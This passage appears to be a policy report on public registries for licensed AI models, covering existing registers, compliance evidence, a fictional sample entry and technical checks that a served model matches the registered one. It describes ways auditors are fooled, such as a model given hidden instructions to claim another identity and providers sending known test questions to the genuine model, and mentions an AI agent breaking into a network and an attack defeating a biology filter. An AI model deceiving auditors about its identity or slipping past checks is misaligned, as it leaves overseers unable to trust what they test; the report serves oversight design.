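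This is the closest any of the registers comes to recording a licence. The permission covers something different from the licences in Western proposals, though, because many of the forbidden answers are political. The pass mark is also far too low for catastrophic risks. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, whereas a safety case about pathogens may depend on failures rarer than one in 10,000.

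No independent study seems to have measured how many Chinese AI services operate without a filing. The CAC said in June 2025 that it had acted against about 3,500 AI products in the first months of a campaign whose targets included unfiled services. That number also covers other violations, but it suggests that the list was far from complete, even though Chinese officials can take a service offline.

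### New York's list of developers

New York will register companies rather than models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It uses the same revenue and computation thresholds as California's strictest rules. Registration was due to open in November 2026 but only becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027, so any list in December 2026 is probably incomplete. Even the full list will be short, because few companies meet both thresholds.

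The statement must include the same company details as the one in the FRONTIER Act. The company renews it every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. The responsible state office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Like the federal bill, this section gives officials no power to reject a truthful statement on safety grounds.

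The list shows that a developer has filed, but not necessarily which models it runs. Developers publish a transparency report for each new model on their own websites. Under the New York State Senate text of the act, incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2028, the office will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year. It may also consider further publication requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps add a list of models without new legislation.

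A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, a tenth of what the penalty under the FRONTIER Act would be. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to send a required document, which may include a missing statement. A large developer could easily afford both penalties, but it has little reason to hide its address. The list will probably be accurate, mainly because it requires so little information.

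| Register | Entries | When the filer must update | Main sanction for not filing | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | None expected before the second half of 2027 | Continuously; no fixed number of days | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | A filing |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | Apparently unpublished | The Commission keeps the list current | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | An official classification |
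| China, recommendation and content-generating algorithms | Thousands | Within 10 working days | Up to 100,000 yuan; suspended updates | A filing |
| China, generative AI services | More than 600 in November 2025 | – | Loss of service | In practice, a permission |
| New York, large frontier developers | Compulsory from January 2027 | Every two years, or after a material change | $1,000 a day | A filing |

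### How complete are governments' own registers?

Most of these registers are too new for anyone to have audited them. Lists of the algorithms that governments themselves use are older, and auditors have compared some of these lists with what departments run.

The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They reported 433, of which only 5% were in the register. Registration was not yet compulsory and many of the systems were experiments, so the organisations had mostly not broken any rule. The auditors also found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems. Without a risk assessment, a department has little information to put in a register.

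Britain's register of algorithmic tools filled slowly at first, even after registration became compulsory. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 37% of 87 government bodies said they had already deployed AI. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to publish a record of each important algorithmic tool. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, or about one for each body that had reported using AI in the survey. This comparison is rough because some tools are exempt, and the register has grown since.

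In the United States, the Government Accountability Office also checked the quality of entries. In 2023 it reviewed the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and found gaps or errors in 15 of the inventories. The Dutch and British figures rely on what organisations told the auditors, who could not count systems that departments had forgotten, so the true gaps may be larger.

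Private companies have done no better when they could decide for themselves whether a rule applied. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and a notice to applicants. Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and an employer that decides its tool doesn't qualify doesn't have to tell anyone.

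That result supports the EU's decision to keep requiring providers to register systems for which they claim an exemption. If the hiring company files nothing, officials cannot tell whether it has a reasonable claim or has never read the act. An entry at least shows them which system to examine.

### Lessons from clinical trial registers

Medical researchers have measured compliance with registers much more thoroughly. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed all 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and for 64% by the end of the study. The government could fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty for AI developers, but at the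 time it had never done so.

In Europe, Goldacre and colleagues (2018) checked 7,274 trials with results due on the EU register and found results for half. Companies had reported 68% of their trials, compared with 11% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. AI developers have more in common with the drug companies, which employ staff to deal with regulators. Reporting that a model is suspended would also be easier than writing up a clinical trial. Even so, the drug companies left about a third of their trials unreported, so an AI authority cannot assume that developers will keep their entries current without supervision.

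The European study's researchers also could not tell whether the sponsor had complied for 29% of all the trials on the register, because data were missing or contradictory, for example about whether a trial had finished. The EU's AI database will depend on the same kind of information, because each provider reports whether its system is still on the market. A company that has stopped selling a product or gone bankrupt has little reason to update its entry.

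Compliance with a registry can rise quickly when filers need the entry for another purpose. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse papers about trials that were not publicly registered. Between May and October of that year the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, without any new law or fine. An AI authority could create a similar incentive by making a licence take effect only once it is on the public register, and by barring cloud companies from hosting models not listed there as licensed. Developers would then want a correct entry on the day of release. The authority should enter suspensions and revocations itself, because a developer that has just lost its permission has an incentive to delay.

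## What a public registry of licensed AI systems would record

A registry entry should list the model's identifier, the licence's current status and expiry date, and the uses it covers, so that a hospital can check the licence before buying a chatbot. The entry should also list the licence conditions, because a model might be allowed to summarise patient records but not to suggest doses.

The registry has to keep every earlier state of an entry, with dates, so that researchers can trace past incidents. If an AI agent broke into a company's network last August, a researcher needs to know which version was in service at the time, which model the developer built it from and what conditions applied. A foreign authority that wants to rely on the decision instead of repeating the tests needs to see the evidence, who checked it and what nobody tested. Most other readers want to know what officials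 decided and why, in a few paragraphs they can follow without technical training.

Existing registers rarely record this much. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers and Inventories* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and looked for 23 kinds of information. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it. Only two had a field for risks, two for outside evaluation, and one for how to appeal. These registers list governments' own software, but a licensing authority that copied their usual template would leave out most of what the researcher and the foreign authority need.

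### The 2024 proposal for a model registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, called for a simple American registry of the largest models. Hadfield and three colleagues worked out the details in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which gives the registry four purposes. It would help officials follow what leading models can do, find the models to which a rule applies, and write better rules later, and it would build technical expertise inside government.

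A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access if the model used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, was trained on more than 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of words), or had more than 10¹² parameters active while running. The training-compute threshold would be only 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on a dangerous field such as biological weapons or hacking, or shown to make harm in such a field easier.

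The developer would report its legal details and contacts, a unique name for each version, and whether that version is on the market. It would also report whether the weights are open, the model's size, a rough description of its architecture, and the computation and data used to train it. Other fields would cover security, intended uses, monitoring after release, and the results of any safety tests the developer has run, although the proposal doesn't require any particular test. The proposal leaves out the location of data centres because a leaked list would help saboteurs.

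Related versions could share an entry as a "family". A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the most capable earlier one by, say, 20% in size, training computation, training data or a dangerous ability, or if it came out two or three years after the first (the proposal gives both figures). Otherwise the developer would only add its name to the entry. This would avoid a lot of paperwork, but if each version is compared with the one before, four increases of 19% would double the training computation (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without a full submission. Each new version should instead be compared with the last one that had a full submission.

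A national agency would run the registry, with little outsourcing. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and developers that failed to comply would face fines, preferably set as a share of turnover. The main sanction would be lost business, because companies would have to check that the models they use are registered, much as American employers check that a new worker may lawfully work. The public could look up whether a model was registered, but everything else would at first stay confidential.

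### Should the registry and the licence be separate?

McKernon and colleagues recommend keeping licensing out of the registry. They argue that licences work in industries that understand their risks and know how to control them, but that AI model testing, laboratory security and incident reporting are all immature. Adding a licence to an early registry would slow releases, raise costs for both sides, provoke resistance from developers and impose duties whose effects nobody understood. A light registry would give officials the information they need to decide later whether a licence is worthwhile.

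This is mainly an argument about when to adopt a licence. Once a legislature has adopted one, there is little reason to keep two sets of records. Developers would have to file the same details twice, and the copies would eventually stop matching. The commercial sanction would also be weaker, because a business that looked up a suspended model would learn only that its developer had registered it.

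There are better reasons for a partial separation. One is that officials will want to watch models that are still too weak to need a licence. A single database can handle this by giving every model above a low threshold an entry, with the licence field marked "not required" until that changes. The other is that a developer may be less frank in a filing that could put its permission to operate at risk. This is harder to solve, but a licensing authority would demand the same facts anyway, so combining the records would probably make developers only slightly less frank.

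In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) still argues for registering frontier models and also proposes a scheme for registering and identifying autonomous agents. If an agent's identifier pointed to the registry entry for its underlying model, a company that found an unfamiliar agent in its network would know whom to contact.

### A sample entry

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn Labs, receives a one-year licence on 1 March 2028 for a model called Tarn 2. A month later, the model's registry entry might look like this.

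| Field | Entry on 1 April 2028 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AI-2028-0017 |
| Developer | Tarn Labs, with a contact for urgent reports |
| Version | Tarn 2.0 |
| Parent model | Tarn 1 (AI-2027-0009), trained further |
| Digest of the weights | 7c1e…b94a |
| Licensed uses | Public chatbot; summaries of patient records for hospitals |
| Conditions | No release of weights; no web browsing; monthly monitoring report |
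| Lawful to supply today | Yes, for both uses |
| Issued and expires | 1 March 2028; 28 February 2029 |
| Safety evidence | No prohibited biology help in 30,000 independent attempts; hacking ability below the agreed limit; a hired team failed to reach the weights |
| Not assessed | Use by children; tasks longer than eight hours |
| Verifier | IVO-006, report of 20 January 2028 |
| Incidents | None reported by 31 March 2028; developer checks 2% of conversations |
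| Decision | Two-page statement of reasons |
| Status history | 10 November 2027, under review; 1 March 2028, licensed |

The parent model is there partly because the computation threshold in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the original training run. If Tarn 1 took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the further training took 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above the bill's threshold. Somebody who saw only the second figure would think the model was well below it. (The digest is a short code calculated from the weights, which customers can use to check the model's identity.)

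The registry can be only as complete as the reports officials receive, so the sample entry lists incidents as "none reported" rather than "none" and states how many conversations the developer checks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company had also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks unclear wording in the law may be partly to blame.

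### How the entry changes

| Date | Status | What officials add |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2028 | 2.0 licensed; 2.1 under review | Application for a version that can browse the web |
| 14 August 2028 | 2.0 and 2.1 licensed | New digest, tests and browsing condition for 2.1; same expiry date |
| 1 December 2028 | 2.0 and 2.1 licensed; renewal of 2.1 under review | Date of the renewal application |
| 12 February 2029 | 2.1 licensed until 28 February 2030 | New evidence; advanced biology for vetted laboratories only |
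| 1 March 2029 | 2.0 lapsed | Note that the developer did not apply to renew it |
| 9 June 2029 | 2.1 suspended as a public chatbot; still licensed for hospitals | Reason (a new attack defeats the biology filter) and conditions for lifting the suspension |
| 17 July 2029 | 2.1 licensed for both uses | Digest of the new filter; result of the independent test |

The July application concerns only the browsing version, so customers can keep using 2.0 in the meantime. Smaller updates within limits agreed in advance would add a version and a digest to the entry without putting the licence under review. At renewal, the new evidence summary appears at the top of the entry, and the old one moves into the history with its dates.

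"Under review" has two meanings. In July 2028 the phrase means that nobody may supply version 2.1 yet, while in December 2028 everybody may, because the old licence is still running. A hospital's purchasing software could easily misread this, so the sample has a separate line on whether supply is lawful today, which officials would complete for each version and use.

If officials had found in June 2029 that Tarn Labs had hidden failed tests, the row would read "revoked" and give the reason and the status of any appeal. If a court later overturned the decision, the revocation should stay in the history next to the court's ruling. If it were deleted, customers who had switched to another model could not show why.

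Each registry entry should record when a change took effect and when it appeared online. Suppose officials suspend a chatbot at 9 a.m. and publish the suspension at 3 p.m. A business that checked the registry at noon and kept using the chatbot acted reasonably, but it can show this only if the registry recorded the publication time.

### What stays confidential

McKernon and colleagues have good reasons for keeping most of their registry closed. Competitors could learn from a model's architecture or training data, and detailed test results could show an attacker how to obtain a dangerous ability. They also cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records, as an example of a government losing data. They add that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny, which is a worrying argument to make about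 a body that decides what may be sold.

A licence decision needs more openness than a filing does. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that nobody approves new medicines by a secret method. Secrecy can also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the administration's review rules are large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

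Export controls provide a precedent for publishing a threshold while keeping the tests classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives encryption key lengths and chip performance as examples. An AI registry could also publish whether a model met each threshold without publishing the test.

| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everybody | The sample entry, its history and the statement of reasons |
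| Vetted researchers and critical customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Test methods, failure rates and incident reports |
| The authority, its verifiers and partner authorities | The full safety case, including training details and security arrangements |
| A few officials with security clearance | Results that would help someone build a weapon or steal the weights |

The most sensitive results should not be in the online database. The entry can record that they exist and where officials keep them.

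The authority, not the developer, should read the full text and decide what to remove from the public version. Each gap should be marked with a reason, such as "trade secret", "security" or "dangerous information", and a review date. Trade secrets usually lose their value in a few years, while a method of making a pathogen more infectious stays dangerous. A line about Tarn 2 might read: "Biology test 14: within the limit. Method withheld as dangerous information. Next review March 2030."

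Sometimes even the bare result is too much to publish. Thieves can learn from "Biology test 14: limit exceeded" which model is worth stealing. Other developers' systems may also have the same weakness, so on 9 June 2029 officials should publish the suspension at once, with a general reason, but wait to describe the attack until other companies have had time to repair their filters.

If the registry listed only licensed models, the public would never learn which applications officials had refused and could not tell whether officials favoured some applicants. But the name of an unreleased product is a legitimate trade secret. The authority could therefore publish each refusal without the applicant's name, then add the name once any appeal has ended or the company has announced the model itself.

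### Mistaking an entry for a guarantee

McKernon and colleagues suggest giving registered developers a digital certificate and a public symbol, which they compare to the padlock that browsers show for secure websites. An authority should be cautious about such a symbol, because many people thought the padlock meant that a site was honest. It meant only that the connection was encrypted, and fraudulent sites could display it too. Google dropped the padlock from its Chrome browser in 2023, after finding that only 11% of participants in a study knew exactly what it meant.

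A symbol for AI models would have the same problem, and a licence would make it worse because officials really have examined the model. Semafor reported "little expectation an AI model can truly be certified as 'safe'", since people use the technology in every industry and safety tests depend on learning from past mistakes. Any symbol should give the licensed use and the expiry date, and link to the live entry. The law could also forbid developers from advertising a licence as proof of safety. The "not assessed" line in the sample probably does more good than a general disclaimer, since a school that reads "use by children" there knows it must make its own checks.

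### Correcting errors and keeping entries current

Each part of an entry should come from the party that knows it. Officials should enter the conditions, the dates, and any suspension or revocation. The developer should report new versions and changed contact details, and the verifier should sign the summary of its own report. Anyone should be able to report an error, and the authority should answer within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days. A developer could lose its customers within hours of a wrongly entered suspension, so the authority should correct that error the same day. After any correction, the old value should remain visible and marked as an error.

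A registry that asks for more information may end up with many blank fields. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields that Das and Guha looked for, but on average only 54.9% of them were filled in for each entry. Argentina's had five, all of which were filled in. An AI authority could prevent such gaps by refusing to issue a licence until the required fields are complete. It should also distinguish "does not apply", "withheld" and "not yet supplied", because a blank could mean any of these.

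The registry would also need to record suspensions as fixed codes that software can read, so that a cloud company could check every model it hosts each hour and automatically stop serving any that were suspended. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) criticises a standard developed for European cities because all its fields are free text and because there is no penalty for leaving "required" fields blank, as participation is voluntary.

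Automatic checks can also fail. If every hospital's software treated a missing response from the registry as a suspension, a registry outage would shut down their AI tools. The software should instead keep using the last known status for a day or two and alert a person.

Twice-yearly updates would be far too slow to keep registry entries current. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that developers make small updates to their models' weights almost weekly, so an entry could fall about 26 versions behind between updates. The developer's release software should instead send each new digest to the registry before the version goes live.

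### Checking that the served model is the registered one

A customer who uses a model through an API sees only its answers, so the provider could list one model in the registry and serve another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain why a provider might do this. A smaller model, or a compressed copy of the same one, costs less to run, and a busy provider may send some requests to whatever model is available. The substitute might be unlicensed, and compression might weaken the safeguards that officials tested.

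Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. When Cai and colleagues gave three models a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's LLaMA, this method became much less accurate. They also trained classifiers to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, such classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time, but theirs did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed copy. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

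A provider that swaps in another model for only a few requests is even harder to catch. If it does this for 2% of requests, an auditor who sends 150 has a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), but then has to pick it out from nearly 150 genuine ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that an honest provider may run the right model slightly differently from the auditor, so a simple comparison can wrongly suggest a swap. The paper's own method needs a copy of the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have, though the authority's testers might.

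Digests offer a stronger check. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different digest, and the digest reveals nothing useful about the weights. The check also needs a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that can sign statements about the software it is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which a registry could use as follows:

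1. Officials calculate the digest of the version they tested and put it in the entry.
2. When a server starts, the sealed environment calculates the digest of the weights it has loaded.
3. The customer's software sends a fresh random number, and the environment signs a statement containing the digest and that number, so the provider cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The customer's software compares the digest with the registry and reads the licence status.

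*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that won't load weights unless their digest matches a registered one. A provider that compresses a model for legitimate reasons would need to register the compressed copy's digest too.

Checking that the weights match is not enough, because much of a safety case can depend on filters and instructions outside the weights. For example, a digest of the weights might not distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Mythos 5, since they differ in their safeguards. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the signed statement also cover the serving code, the filters and the settings for choosing words, with a tamper-evident log of every change. The Tarn 2 entry would then need a digest for each of these, as it has for the new filter in July 2029.

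Customers of the big commercial models mostly can't do this yet. Microsoft's Azure has a service with a publicly verifiable list of approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer such checks through their model APIs, though both companies' clouds have suitable hardware. It also found no documentation of the feature from OpenAI or Anthropic, though Anthropic has published a technical design. It estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. Until then, inspectors would have to check the servers directly.

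Digests can also link the safety evidence to the right model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran safety benchmarks inside a sealed environment and published proof linking the results to the exact weights, test code and data, without revealing the weights. The prototype cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary testing on graphics chips. At that price, an authority might reserve the method for the few tests on which a licence depends.

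### Linking national registries

If Tarn Labs also sells its model in Britain and Japan, three authorities will hold entries for it. Without a common identifier, even finding the matching entries is difficult. Das and Guha compared the Dutch government's register, which had 1,507 records, with a European collection that had 168 records for the Netherlands. They could confirm only nine matches. They may have missed others because the two sources described the same system differently. They recommend a small set of shared fields, including an identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of use and the date of the last update. Each country could then add its own fields.

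McKernon and colleagues would go further and let registration in one country satisfy the duty to register in another. That is reasonable for a filing, but a licence decision reflects national judgements about acceptable risk. Britain might accept the American test results and still demand a stricter condition for hospitals. The British entry should then link to the American one and record which evidence the British authority relied on and what it decided independently.

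When one country suspends a licence, other countries' registries should show the suspension as a warning. When American officials suspend the chatbot on 9 June 2029, the suspension could automatically appear in its British entry and trigger a review of its British licence, with supply still lawful in Britain until British officials decide. If suspensions took effect everywhere automatically, a government that withdrew a model for political reasons would also withdraw it in every other country.

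Authorities can share confidential evidence only through a secure channel, and only if their own laws allow it. One of Conner's open questions about the unpublished American framework is whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. American states also need such a channel. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its portal for registering developers, while California and Illinois have their own reporting rules. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulation so that the states don't have to build a new one.
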